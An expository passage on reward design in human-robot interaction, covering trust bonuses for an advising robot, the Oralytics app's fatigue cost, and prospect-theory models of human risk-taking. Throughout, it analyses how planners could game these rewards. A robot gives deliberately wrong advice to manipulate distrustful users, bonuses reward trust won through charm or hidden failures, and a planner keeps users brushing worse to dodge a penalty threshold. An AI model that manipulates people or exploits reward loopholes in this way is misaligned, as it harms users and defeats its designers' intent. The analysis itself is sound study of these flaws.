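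So the bonus works only if trust has passed 0.5 before the weight fades. From a start of α = 50 and β = 100, five correct recommendations in a row would be enough. But an honest robot that is right 75% of the time gains an average of 7.5 in α and 5 in β per site, so the two totals would take 20 sites to become equal, and the mission has only 15.

Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions for each combination of settings. When the robot was accurate and people actually followed the reverse-psychology model, the bonus's effect depended heavily on starting trust. From a starting trust of 0.67, the bonus changed the average task reward from −798 to −801 and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63. That 3-point loss is barely distinguishable from random variation. From a starting trust of 0.33, the bonus lowered the average task reward from −768 to −833 and raised final trust from 0.22 to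 0.35. With an honest robot, trust would have ended at 0.48, so the robot with the bonus must still have given a lot of bad advice.

The bonus looks more useful when the robot is wrong about people. For an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33, the simulation gave these averages:

| Robot assumes that distrustful people | Bonus | Task reward if they do the opposite | Task reward if they ignore it | Final trust |
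|---|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite | no | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| do the opposite | yes | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| ignore it | no | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| ignore it | yes | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

Final trust is the same for both kinds of people because, in the model, it depends only on whether the advice was right. If people ignore a robot they distrust, a robot that wrongly expects them to do the opposite earns −809, while one with the correct assumption earns −711. A better scanner doesn't help the mistaken robot, which earned −803 with a poor one. The bonus recovers 46 of the 98 points lost to the wrong assumption.

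A designer could also avoid the manipulation by having the robot assume disuse, with no bonus at all. If fewer than about 47% of distrustful people do the opposite, this honest robot earns the most on average. If more do, the manipulative robot earns the most. The robot with the bonus never earns the most, whatever the mix of people, but the bonus limits the worst-case loss. That robot falls at most 65 points short of the best robot for either kind of person, while the manipulative robot can fall 98 points short and the honest one 110. This is a reasonable argument for the bonus if the designer cares only about task reward and knows nothing about the users, but it is much weaker than the claim that the bonus corrects manipulation.

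### A bonus with a limit on its cost

The 2021 paper gives no general method for choosing λ, and the 2023 paper tries to provide one. It draws on *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a system's learning. These extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a program that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead, because each lap earned it the same bonus again.

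Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proved that another form is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the system moves from s to a new state s', it receives

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a mission of N steps, the discounted bonuses telescope. Each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, which leaves

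γ^N·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy then receives the same total bonus, −Φ(first state), so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

A mission that ends is different because no later step cancels the final potential, which biases the total reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the usual solution, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Guo and colleagues deliberately keep the bias, which amounts to a single reward for the person's trust at the end of the mission.

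The bound on the task loss follows in a few lines. Let V(π) be the expected task reward of a policy π, and F(π) the expected potential of its final state. Let π* be the best policy for the task alone and π' the best policy with the bonus. Since π' has the highest total with the bonus, and the first potential is the same for both,

V(π') + γ^N·F(π') ≥ V(π*) + γ^N·F(π*)

Rearranging gives

V(π*) − V(π') ≤ γ^N·[F(π') − F(π*)]

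The left side is the task reward the robot loses because of the bonus. To keep this loss within a chosen limit ε, the designer needs a potential whose values at any two final states the robot could reach differ by at most γ^(−N)·ε.

Guo and colleagues choose a potential proportional to good experience, Φ = a·α. Over N sites, the robot can add anything from 0 to 10N to α, so the largest coefficient that respects the limit is

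a = γ^(−N)·ε / (10N)

For a mission of 15 sites with γ = 0.9 and ε = 30, this gives a ≈ 0.97. Suppose α is 100. A success raises it to 110, and the robot receives 0.97 × (0.9 × 110 − 100), or about −1. A failure leaves it at 100, and the robot receives 0.97 × (0.9 × 100 − 100), or about −10. The bonus is negative in both cases, even though a success increases trust. Only the 8.7-point difference between success and failure affects the robot's choices, and it is the same at every value of α.

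The telescoped sum makes the scheme easier to see. With these numbers, the discounted bonuses for the whole mission add up to

2 × (number of successes) − 0.77 × (starting α)

Each correct recommendation is worth 2 points, whenever it happens. Fifteen of them are worth 30, which is the limit ε.

This also explains why, when ε was large, the researchers' plots of expected total reward, with the bonus included, showed higher values for people who started with low trust. The second term subtracts a fixed amount that grows with starting α. At ε = 30, it subtracts 39 points for a person who starts at α = 50 and 77 points for one who starts at α = 100. At ε = 300, the largest value in the simulation, the deductions are ten times as large and far outweigh the differences in task reward. The researchers suggested that there might be more potential for earning the bonus with people who start with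 low trust, but the number of correct recommendations the robot can make is the same for everyone. The robot can't choose its partner's starting trust, so the deduction doesn't affect its advice.

The two bonuses differ most in timing. The 2021 bonus is strong at first, then almost disappears. Under the 2023 bonus, a success is always worth 2 points, valued from the start of the mission, but the planner discounts later task rewards, so the bonus grows relative to the task rewards as the mission goes on. At the last site, the bonus favours a success by the full 8.7 points. If the danger there is 6%, the robot gains by reversing its advice only when trust is below 0.40, compared with about 0.5 under the 2021 bonus.

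A limit of 30 therefore leaves some manipulation in place. In the simulation, the robot gave honest advice at the first site in more trust states as ε increased, and in most of them at ε = 300. But a limit of 300 is no real guarantee, because no policy could lose that much on average. With the costs in the table, the gap between always making the right choice about gear and always making the wrong one averages about 23 points per site. After discounting, that comes to at most 233 points on average, however long the mission.

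### Losing trust to win it back

A robot might try to exploit a bonus for gaining trust by deliberately losing some trust with little sacrifice, then collecting the bonus for regaining it. If it starts from α = 100 and β = 50, where trust is 0.67, one failure followed by four successes brings the totals to 140 and 70. Trust is then exactly what it was at the start, so the robot has gained none overall.

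Under the 2021 bonus, the robot would earn the bonus at four of the five sites, one fewer than if it had succeeded at all five. The size of the bonus doesn't depend on how much trust rises, so a failure never makes later successes more valuable, and delaying them makes them worth less because the weight λ falls. However, the bonus doesn't penalize failures, so a robot that alternates between right and wrong advice still earns about half of the available bonuses while trust falls from 0.67 towards one third.

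The 2023 bonus would give the robot 8 points for the same five sites, compared with 10 for five successes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that single steps around a loop may earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping, because the sum always reduces to the same end terms. The robot in this example hasn't strictly gone round a loop, because α has grown by 40 even though trust is unchanged. The potential counts successes and leaves out β, but this does no harm in a mission of fixed length, where each additional success means one fewer failure and therefore higher final trust.

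### Looking right in hindsight

Both bonuses are more vulnerable in how they define success. The robot succeeds when its advice matches what is actually in the site, even if other advice would have been better given the known odds. With the point values in these simulations, the two standards are almost the same, since gear is worth wearing when the chance of a threat is above 47%, and recommending it is more likely than not to count as a success when that chance is above 50%. But if the penalty for an injury were 1,000 points instead of 100, gear would be the right choice whenever the chance of a threat was above about 4%. At 10%, a careful robot would recommend gear and look wrong nine times out of ten, so either bonus would reward the robot for recommending going in without it.

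In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in a simulation of a similar mission. When the robot and the simulated person were both extremely risk-averse, trust was generally very low even though they had the same priorities. The robot chose its advice by expected reward, but the person judged it by how each site turned out, so sensible caution looked excessive. The robot had no trust bonus, but one would have given it an incentive to be less careful than its partner wanted.

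Neither bonus depends on whether the trust is deserved. This makes little difference in the simulations, because only correct advice raises trust there. Real trust has other sources, and Guo and Yang mention a robot's human-like appearance and the user's age and culture. If a robot estimated trust from questionnaires or from how often people complied, a bonus would also reward trust gained through charm or through hidden failures like those of the trust-maximising robot arm. The bonus also continues to reward trust when people already trust the robot too much.

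The 2023 paper outlines a version of the bonus meant to calibrate trust. The designer picks a target level of trust t*, and the bonus is positive when trust moves towards t* and negative when it moves away. Guo and colleagues didn't simulate this version, and the target is hard to choose. In the model, trust in a robot that is right 75% of the time settles at 0.60, because people weigh failures twice as heavily as successes. Honest advice therefore could not keep trust at 0.75, the target that would match the robot's accuracy. A target of 0.60 would be achievable, but people would then rely on the robot less than its accuracy justifies.

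In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) later gave a bonus of this kind to a drone that advised 45 people as they searched 100 virtual houses. The drone used a reverse-psychology model of people, and the weight on its trust bonus was proportional to √(N − i) at house i of N, falling to zero at the last house. Trust generally rose after good advice and fell after bad advice, as the model predicts. But every participant worked with a drone that had the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made the drone more honest.

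The same group later dropped both the reverse-psychology model and the bonus. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* describes two experiments with 54 participants in total. The robot instead assumed that people who ignore its advice usually choose what seems best to them, and its reward covered only health and time. One version of the robot learned how each person weighed the two and adopted those weights. When the robot started without a good estimate of people's priorities, this version earned more trust than the versions that kept their own weights, and the teams performed equally well. When it started with a good estimate, adopting each person's weights brought no clear benefit.

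## Message fatigue as a cost in a toothbrushing app

The two trust bonuses for the search mission were used only with simulated people, apart from a later variant on a drone. But a penalty for tiring people out with messages has been used in a clinical trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Each user gets an electric toothbrush that records every session. Twice a day, an hour before the user's usual brushing time, the app either sends a prompt or stays silent. A prompt might tell users that they have won a gift for themselves or for a charity, or give them feedback on their brushing.

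Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, gave the app this reward:

R = Q − C

Q is the quality of the next brushing session, and C is a cost for fatigue. Q equals the number of seconds the person brushed minus the seconds in which they pressed too hard, capped at 180. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them scores 120. Dentists recommend two minutes, so the cap removes any gain from making people brush for too long. Q ignores how evenly people brush, so someone who gently brushed the same two teeth for three minutes would get the maximum score. Evenness was left out because the toothbrush recorded it in only about 82% of sessions in an earlier pilot.

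### Why the app doesn't plan ahead

The designers believed that a prompt would either help the next brushing session or have no effect on it, but that too many prompts would make later ones less effective. People might get used to the prompts or find them a burden. A planner could account for these delayed effects if it had information on how each prompt changed a person's later responses.

Oralytics had little data from which to learn this. Each participant would use the app for 70 days, or 140 decisions, and brushing is erratic. In an earlier study without prompts, the 31 participants skipped 53% of possible brushing sessions. A planner that learned from such data would probably make large forecasting errors. The algorithm also had to run reliably without major changes, because clinical trial rules required the researchers to register its design in advance.

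Trella and colleagues therefore chose a contextual bandit, which considers only the immediate reward. They point out that a bandit is equivalent to a planner with a discount factor of zero, and that a planner with little data can choose better actions when its discount factor is artificially low. The bandit fits one linear model to the data from all participants and updates it once a week. The model uses the time of day, recent brushing quality, the recent number of prompts, and whether the person opened the app the day before to predict how much a prompt will add to the reward.

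Without a correction, a bandit would send too many prompts if their effect wore off. The cost C corrects for this. Like the penalty in the example of the two exercise reminders, it represents the future brushing lost by sending a prompt. The designers set C by hand and call it a "crude proxy" for this delayed effect.

### The cost of one more prompt

When the app stays silent, C is zero. When it sends a prompt,

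C = ξ₁·1(B̄ > 111)·1(Ā > 0.5) + ξ₂·1(Ā > 0.8)

1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of the past week's 14 decisions at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions, with the latest counting for 11% of the total and the oldest for 4%. After a week without prompts, Ā rises above 0.5 after six prompts in a row and above 0.8 after ten.

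The first term reflects the belief that people who already brush well get annoyed sooner. The threshold of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, and the team's experts chose 0.5 and 0.8. The 2022 paper planned to set both weights, ξ₁ and ξ₂, to 100. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that the trial used 80 and 40 instead. For a person whose average quality is 120 and who brushes for 120 seconds after a prompt, the reward would be:

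| Recent prompt rate Ā | Weights of 100 and 100 | Weights of 80 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.85 | −80 | 0 |

Suppose the same person would brush for 105 seconds without a prompt. Staying silent then gives the app a reward of 105, so it should send the prompt at a rate of 0.4 and stay silent at the two higher rates. The choice of weights makes no difference here, because the prompt adds only 15 seconds and any ξ₁ above 15 would rule it out at a rate of 0.6.

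In practice, the weights affect the app's decisions less directly. The app's linear model can't reproduce a cost that jumps from 0 to 80, so it approximates the jump with a slope. A large weight can therefore make prompts look worse even at rates where the formula sets the cost at 0. The app also randomises its decisions, keeping the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so that the researchers can measure the prompts' effects. Even someone for whom every prompt looked harmful would receive about 28 over the 70 days.

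HeartSteps, the walking app described earlier, penalizes message dose more smoothly than Oralytics, without thresholds. In Oralytics, a prompt loses half its weight after nine or ten decisions, or nearly five days, and drops out of the average after seven days. The Oralytics formula also stays fixed, while HeartSteps updates its penalty every night. However, as Trella and colleagues point out, the HeartSteps penalty depends only on past messages and ignores how well the person has been doing, so an extra suggestion carries the same penalty for someone who walks every day as for someone who never does.

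### A simulator with the same thresholds

The designers chose the weights by simulating the trial with 72 users and 140 decisions per user. They based the simulated users on models fitted to 13 real people. Those people had never received prompts, so the designers had to assume how much a prompt would help and how quickly the effect would wear off.

A simulated user becomes habituated when Ā is above 0.8, or when Ā is above 0.5 and B̄ is above 111. From the next decision on, the simulator multiplies the effect of prompts by a factor E. If the user still meets either condition a week later, the simulator multiplies the effect by E again. Otherwise, the effect recovers completely. The designers tried E = 0.8, 0.5 and 0, where 0 means that prompts have no effect. For each value, they ran 100 simulated trials for every combination of weights in a grid.

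For all three values of E, setting both weights to zero gave the worst brushing quality, both on average and at the 25th percentile of users, which the designers included to check on people who brush poorly. Stronger habituation generally favoured higher weights. With E = 0.8, the best ξ₁ for average quality was zero, which suggests that the benefit of extra prompts to good brushers outweighed the mild habituation they caused.

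These results provide little evidence about whether the formula describes real fatigue, because the simulator uses exactly the same thresholds as the formula. A penalty that begins when simulated users start to tire is likely to help them. A harder test would have used simulated users whose thresholds differed from the formula's, or who tired gradually with every prompt.

In the simulator, a weight of 100 is about right for the strongest habituation. Suppose each prompt adds 15 seconds of brushing and the app sends seven a week. If prompts stop working for a week, the person loses 7 × 15 = 105 seconds. If prompts keep half their effect (E = 0.5), the loss is about 52 seconds, and if they keep 80% (E = 0.8), it is 21. The right weight therefore depends on how strongly real people habituate, which nobody had measured.

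The formula also applies the cost one prompt too late. After five prompts in a row, Ā is 0.48, so a sixth incurs no cost. The sixth prompt raises Ā to 0.56 and habituates a simulated good brusher, but the formula doesn't apply a cost until the seventh. A correct estimate of lost future value would assign a cost to the sixth.

For the final design, Trella and colleagues repeated the exercise with 70 simulated users, based on 31 real people, in 12 environments that combined the three strengths of habituation with two sizes of prompt effect and two models of brushing without prompts. Average brushing quality was between 63 and 76 seconds per session, and the best and worst weights in each environment produced averages only about one to three seconds apart. The choice of weights therefore made a small difference, even with a simulator that shared the reward function's thresholds.

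In a pilot with nine people, those who had recently received more prompts tended to brush for longer, which gave no sign that a penalty was necessary. But the same data implied that a prompt made people brush less at the next session. The researchers considered this nonsensical, so they had less confidence in the other finding too. They lowered the weights to 80 and 40, which still did well in the simulations.

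Nine people are too few to settle either question. A prompt could still have an immediate negative effect, since an annoyed person might put off brushing because an app told them to. The simulator rules this out by setting any negative effect of a prompt to zero, and the cost formula covers only how much a prompt weakens later ones.

### What the first trial found

The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault corrupted the data of seven patients, so Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed the other 72 in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*.

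They asked whether the algorithm had learned when prompts are useful, or whether its apparent discoveries were accidents of random sending. For each of 16 situations, they built a simulation from the trial data in which a prompt had no advantage in that situation, and ran the algorithm in it 500 times. If the algorithm's estimates in the real trial drifted well away from those in the simulations, this was evidence of real learning. The paper highlights three situations:

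| Time | Recent quality | Recent prompt rate | Opened app the day before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Learned that a prompt helps |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Learned that a prompt doesn't help |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Apparent benefit probably due to chance |

The first two results go against the algorithm's starting assumptions. Based on the pilot, the designers had set these at a gain of 53 seconds from prompting people who had opened the app the day before, and no gain from prompting anyone else.

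The table seems to fit the idea that frequent prompts wear off, but the situations differ in several ways at once. The prompt in the second row may fail because the person has had many prompts, or because someone who already brushes for 100 seconds has less to gain. The algorithm also learned about R rather than Q, so a prompt that "doesn't help" is one that fails to raise the reward after the fatigue penalty. The estimate may therefore partly reflect the penalty the designers chose.

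The penalty can't have applied very often. At three quarters of the decisions in the trial, the recent prompt rate was about 45% or lower, which is below both thresholds. Recent brushing quality was also about 100 seconds or lower at three quarters of decisions, so good brushers, as the formula defines them, were uncommon too. Although the penalty is meant to lower prompt rates, many of the low rates have a simpler explanation. When the algorithm estimates that a prompt will make no difference, its rule for turning estimates into probabilities gives only about a one-in-three chance of sending one. This rule alone would keep most people's rates below 50%.

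The cost term doesn't protect a person who stops opening the app. The phone receives new instructions only when the user opens the app, so each download includes a schedule for the full 70 days. After the first two weeks, this schedule sends prompts with a fixed probability of 0.5. Someone who gives up on the app because of fatigue would eventually receive about seven prompts a week, a higher rate than most participants had at most times. After five days without app activity, staff would also text the person, and if that didn't work, they would phone five days later. Neither the text nor the call counts towards Ā.

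The trial had other safeguards against excessive prompting. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard on which staff checked daily how many prompts each participant had received. The software also alerted the engineers if the algorithm scheduled too many or too few. By spring 2024, the algorithm had not caused any such problems. These checks don't depend on a correct theory of fatigue, so they would also catch some failures that the cost term misses.

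The trial's main question was whether sending a prompt improved the next brushing session. Its planned analysis uses brushing quality Q instead of the reward, so the algorithm can't look successful merely by avoiding its own penalty. The re-sampling study left that analysis for later. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which uses the trial's data, notes that the prompt times stayed fixed throughout the trial. If a participant started to brush at a different hour, the prompts could arrive at a useless time and still count in full towards Ā.

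A second trial has not produced results yet. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) expected it to start in late spring 2025 and to compare ordinary dental care with ordinary care plus the app. Tundra Space's registry listing, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, appears to describe the same trial and gives a start date of January 2026, a target of 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. Zhang and colleagues had planned to compare the two groups' dental health, but according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, the main outcome is now how closely participants follow brushing recommendations over 19 weeks.

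This trial could show that the whole package works, but not whether the fatigue cost contributes anything. Testing that would require comparing versions of the app with and without the cost.

### What a planner could do with the thresholds

The bandit responds to B̄ and Ā but has no incentive to change them for later benefit. If the designers replaced it with a planner that kept the reward Q − C and used C as its only model of fatigue, the planner would search for ways to send as many prompts as possible without crossing a threshold at the wrong moment.

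For a person who brushes well, the planner could send a prompt every evening and none in the morning. Ā is 0.48 at each evening decision, so the prompt adds no cost. By the next morning Ā has risen to 0.52, but the planner sends nothing then, so the cost is again zero. In the designers' simulator, however, a person can become habituated at any decision, whether or not the app sends a prompt, and this simulated user would exceed the limit every morning. With E = 0.5, the effect of the prompts would halve each week, and after four weeks a prompt that once added 15 seconds would add less than one. This is a clear case of exploiting model error, because the total fatigue cost would still be zero for a person who hardly responds to prompts any more.

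The threshold for brushing quality creates a different problem. If someone who always scores 120 misses one session, B̄ falls to 107. It then stays below 111 for the next six decisions, or three days, during which the first term of the cost disappears. If a person skipped a session because they were sick of the prompts, the formula would penalize further prompts less. The bandit uses the same formula, so it has this problem too. A planner would not gain by causing the missed session, though, because it would lose 120 seconds of brushing, and the three or so extra prompts it could send would recover only about 45 seconds, at 15 seconds each.

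A planner might, however, deliberately keep people below the threshold. Suppose a person brushes for 100 seconds without a prompt and 120 with one. If the app sent three out of every four possible prompts, the average would be 115. But above 111 the person counts as a good brusher, and each prompt sent at that rate subtracts 80 points. The planner would score higher by sending slightly more than half of the possible prompts and holding the average just below 111. The person would brush only about four seconds less per session, but the app would be deliberately keeping them from brushing better because the score is based on the assumption that good brushers are easier to annoy.

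A smoother penalty would remove the jumps that make these strategies worthwhile. If the planner could learn real habituation accurately, keeping C would penalize the same fatigue twice. With only 140 decisions per person, the designers had good reasons not to build such a planner. As a useful side effect, the bandit's short horizon removes the incentive to plan around the formula.

### Fatigue in physical work

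In Oralytics, the reward accounts for message fatigue only because it reduces future brushing. Physical fatigue, by contrast, can injure a worker, so a designer may want to penalise it even when output stays high.

A designer could also reward an assembly-line planner for matching the work to the worker's current fatigue and for keeping trust high. The planner would then give demanding tasks to a fresh worker and lighter ones to a tired worker. This is sensible at any single moment, but if every good match earns the same amount, the planner scores as well over a whole shift with an exhausted worker on light tasks as with a fresh worker on heavy ones. The reward gives it no incentive to prevent exhaustion unless it also includes output or a separate penalty for fatigue. A trust term wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a worker may trust a robot that always seems to adjust when they are tired.

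Physical work allows better measurements of fatigue than a count of messages. Sensors on the skin can detect the electrical activity of a muscle, which changes as the muscle tires. Heart rate, eye movements and brain activity give less direct signs of mental fatigue. These signals depend on the person's current state, while Ā depends only on what the app has done to them. The signals can still mislead a planner. If the sensors cover only the shoulder, a robot could lower the measured fatigue by handing over parts in a way that strains the worker's back. A worker whose muscles are rested may also be mentally exhausted from watching the robot, so one kind of measurement can't replace the other.

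### Users who plan badly

The Oralytics formula predicts when prompts will lose their effect but offers no account of why a person skips brushing. A model of a *boundedly rational* user, meaning someone who tries to choose well but with limited foresight or attention, can give reasons that a designer can read and check. In a simple version, the person brushes when

d·b > e

Here b is the benefit the person expects from healthy teeth, e is the effort of brushing now, and d, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to later benefits. If b is 10, e is 4 and d is 0.3, the person doesn't brush, because the weighted benefit, 3, is less than the effort, 4.

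In this model, a well-timed reminder might reduce the effort to 2 because the person no longer has to remember. Information about gum disease might raise the expected benefit to 15, which brings d·b to 4.5. A small gift gives an immediate benefit, so it works even for someone who gives the future almost no weight. The model also makes fatigue easier to interpret. If reminders stop working but feedback still helps, the person may have stopped noticing the reminders, and sending fewer messages of every kind would be the wrong response.

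Brushing records alone can't identify these numbers. Someone with d = 0.3 and b = 10 behaves exactly like someone with d = 0.6 and b = 5, although the first person undervalues the future and the second doesn't expect much benefit from brushing. Oralytics chose each type of prompt with equal probability, and comparing people's responses to the different types could help separate the two explanations. A designer would still have to assume that each type of message changes only one part of the model.

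A more accurate model would also give a planner more ways to raise its score. If the planner learned that a person responds mainly to immediate payoffs, it could rely on gifts and never try to change how much benefit the person expects from healthy teeth. Brushing quality would rise while the gifts continued. Under a 70-day reward, this would be a success even if the person went back to skipping sessions on day 71.

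## Robots that expect people to misjudge risk

In the toothbrushing example, people skipped brushing because they gave too little weight to the future. People also handle uncertain outcomes in ways that a simple model of reward maximisation doesn't predict. The best-known account of these patterns is *prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. A robot that shares a road or a table with people can use the theory to predict what they will do, but a system could also use it to sell them bad bets.

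### What a gamble is worth to a person

Prospect theory assumes that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, usually what they have now, and not by the total they end up with. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the value of gaining or losing x dollars is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25·(−x)^0.88 for a loss, where x is negative

The exponent 0.88 flattens the curve as amounts grow, so a gain of $200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The factor 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, making a loss of $100 weigh 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100.

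Suppose a gamble has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = $60. On the value scale, the win is worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the loss is worth −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1. A certain gain of about $30 has the same value, so this person values the gamble at about half its expected value.

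That calculation uses the true probabilities. Prospect theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities, and lower values distort them more. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use a γ of 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. It gives these weights:

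| Probability | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 11% | 25% | 46% | 68% | 86% |

According to the theory, people give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. In the gamble, the likely win therefore counts for less and the unlikely loss for more, which cuts the gamble's worth from about $30 to about $8. The same distortion makes long shots attractive, so the theory can explain why one person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The weights describe people's choices rather than their beliefs, so someone may know that a chance is 5% and still act as if it were 11%.

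### Drivers at a yellow light

Robots usually predict people with the *noisily rational* model, which makes better options more likely but allows for mistakes. The probability that a person chooses action a is

P(a) = exp(θ·R(a)) / Σ exp(θ·R(a'))

where R(a) is the expected reward of the action and the sum runs over all the available actions. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as θ grows they choose the best action almost every time. The table-clearing arm used the two-option version of this formula with θ = 1. Whatever the value of θ, though, the model can never make a worse option more likely than a better one. If most people choose the worse option, its closest prediction is an even split.

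*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) keeps the formula but replaces R(a) with the action's value under prospect theory. Its "risk-aware" model has six adjustable numbers instead of one. It keeps θ and adds a loss-aversion factor, an exponent and a probability-curve parameter for gains, and a separate pair for losses.

First, 30 people on Mechanical Turk were asked to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a late fee. In the high-risk version, the light turned red 95% of the time, so stopping was the better choice. In the low-risk version, it turned red 5% of the time, so accelerating was better. Some questions stated the probability, while others described what had happened to 380 earlier drivers. Half of the questions had an eight-second time limit.

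According to a 2021 version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, 55% to 80% of people stopped in each condition. In the low-risk version, accelerating carries a 5% chance of a $500 fine, so the expected fine is $25. With the standard parameters, prospect theory predicts that a driver would accept a late fee of up to about $40 to avoid that risk. The caution comes entirely from overweighting the 5% chance. Loss aversion plays no part, because both options are losses.

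The researchers scored each model by the mismatch between the predicted and actual shares of people who stopped, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. All of the advantage came from the low-risk version. In the high-risk version, where most people made the better choice, the two models did about equally well (p = 0.67). When one option was far better, people chose it in 93% of trials, so the simpler, noisily rational model is probably good enough for those decisions too.

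This comparison favours the risk-aware model. Kwon and colleagues tested both models on the same choices used to fit them, and with two options, each condition yields a single percentage, which six adjustable parameters can easily match. The statistical tests also appear to treat each of the 30 parameter samples from the fitting procedure as an observation. In the later cup-stacking survey, for example, the test has 29 degrees of freedom although 50 people took part. The tiny p-values are therefore weak evidence that the result would hold for other people.

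A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is a better test. Seventeen people played two maze games with uncertain rewards, and the researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and tested them on the other. The risk-aware model predicted the new moves better (p < 0.05). Twelve of the 17 chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2, although the gamble is worth only 1.25 points on average. But 15 also avoided a 5% chance of losing 10 points by turning down a route that was better on average. Overweighting small chances can explain both choices.

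The paper's opening example is a self-driving car that must decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming driver, who might run the light. The study's participants, however, erred towards stopping. If the car expects drivers to be evenly split between stopping and accelerating, and therefore waits, it loses a few seconds but doesn't cause a crash. It would be more dangerous for the car to turn because it expects the driver to stop, only for the driver to accelerate. Kwon and colleagues showed that their model could fit drivers who accelerate, but only with simulated choices.

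### Stacking cups with a robot

In the second study, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. The unstable tower took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time and then earned nothing, according to Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work. The unstable tower was therefore worth 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

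Of 50 people surveyed online, 84% chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model scored −1.3, about the same as a coin toss, and the risk-aware model scored −8.7.

Prospect theory with its usual parameters would have wrongly predicted that people would choose the unstable tower. The 105 points have a value of 60.1 and the 20 points a value of 14.0. If a 20% chance counts as 25.5%, the unstable tower is worth 0.255 × 60.1 = 15.3, more than the stable tower's 14.0. The robot predicted the stable tower because the researchers had fitted the parameters to people's choices. The usual parameters may have failed because participants learned the odds by watching five videos, in which four unstable towers fell, and weighed them differently from a stated probability.

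Ten people then worked with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot using the noisily rational model and one with a robot using the risk-aware model. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the noisily rational model reached for the cup that suited the unstable tower, often got in the person's way, and had to replan its movement. Teams finished faster with the risk-aware robot (t(9) = 2.89, p < 0.05), and participants rated it as more efficient. Its arm also travelled a shorter distance, which the researchers used as a sign of safety. They report this difference as significant too, but its t-value of 2.24 is just below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test.

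The result shows that predicting the right tower helps the team, but a robot that tracked which tower people usually built during practice would have made the same prediction. A theory of risk is more useful when the odds or rewards change and past choices no longer predict what people will do, as in the mazes.

### Predicting, adopting or correcting a bias

Kwon and colleagues' robot predicts that people will misjudge risk, but its own reward still depends on the task. It can plan around a cautious partner without becoming cautious itself. This approach suits any system that must coordinate with people whose choices it doesn't control.

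A designer can also build the bias into the system's own attitude to risk. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) trains agents to maximise the prospect-theory value of the reward from a whole episode, instead of its average. In a simulation of a robot moving through a crowd, this made bad outcomes less frequent and the best outcomes only slightly worse, provided that the designers chose suitable parameters. The paper argues for copying people because they pay attention to rare disasters, which an average can hide. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) aims instead to make an agent act as its human user would in the same situation.

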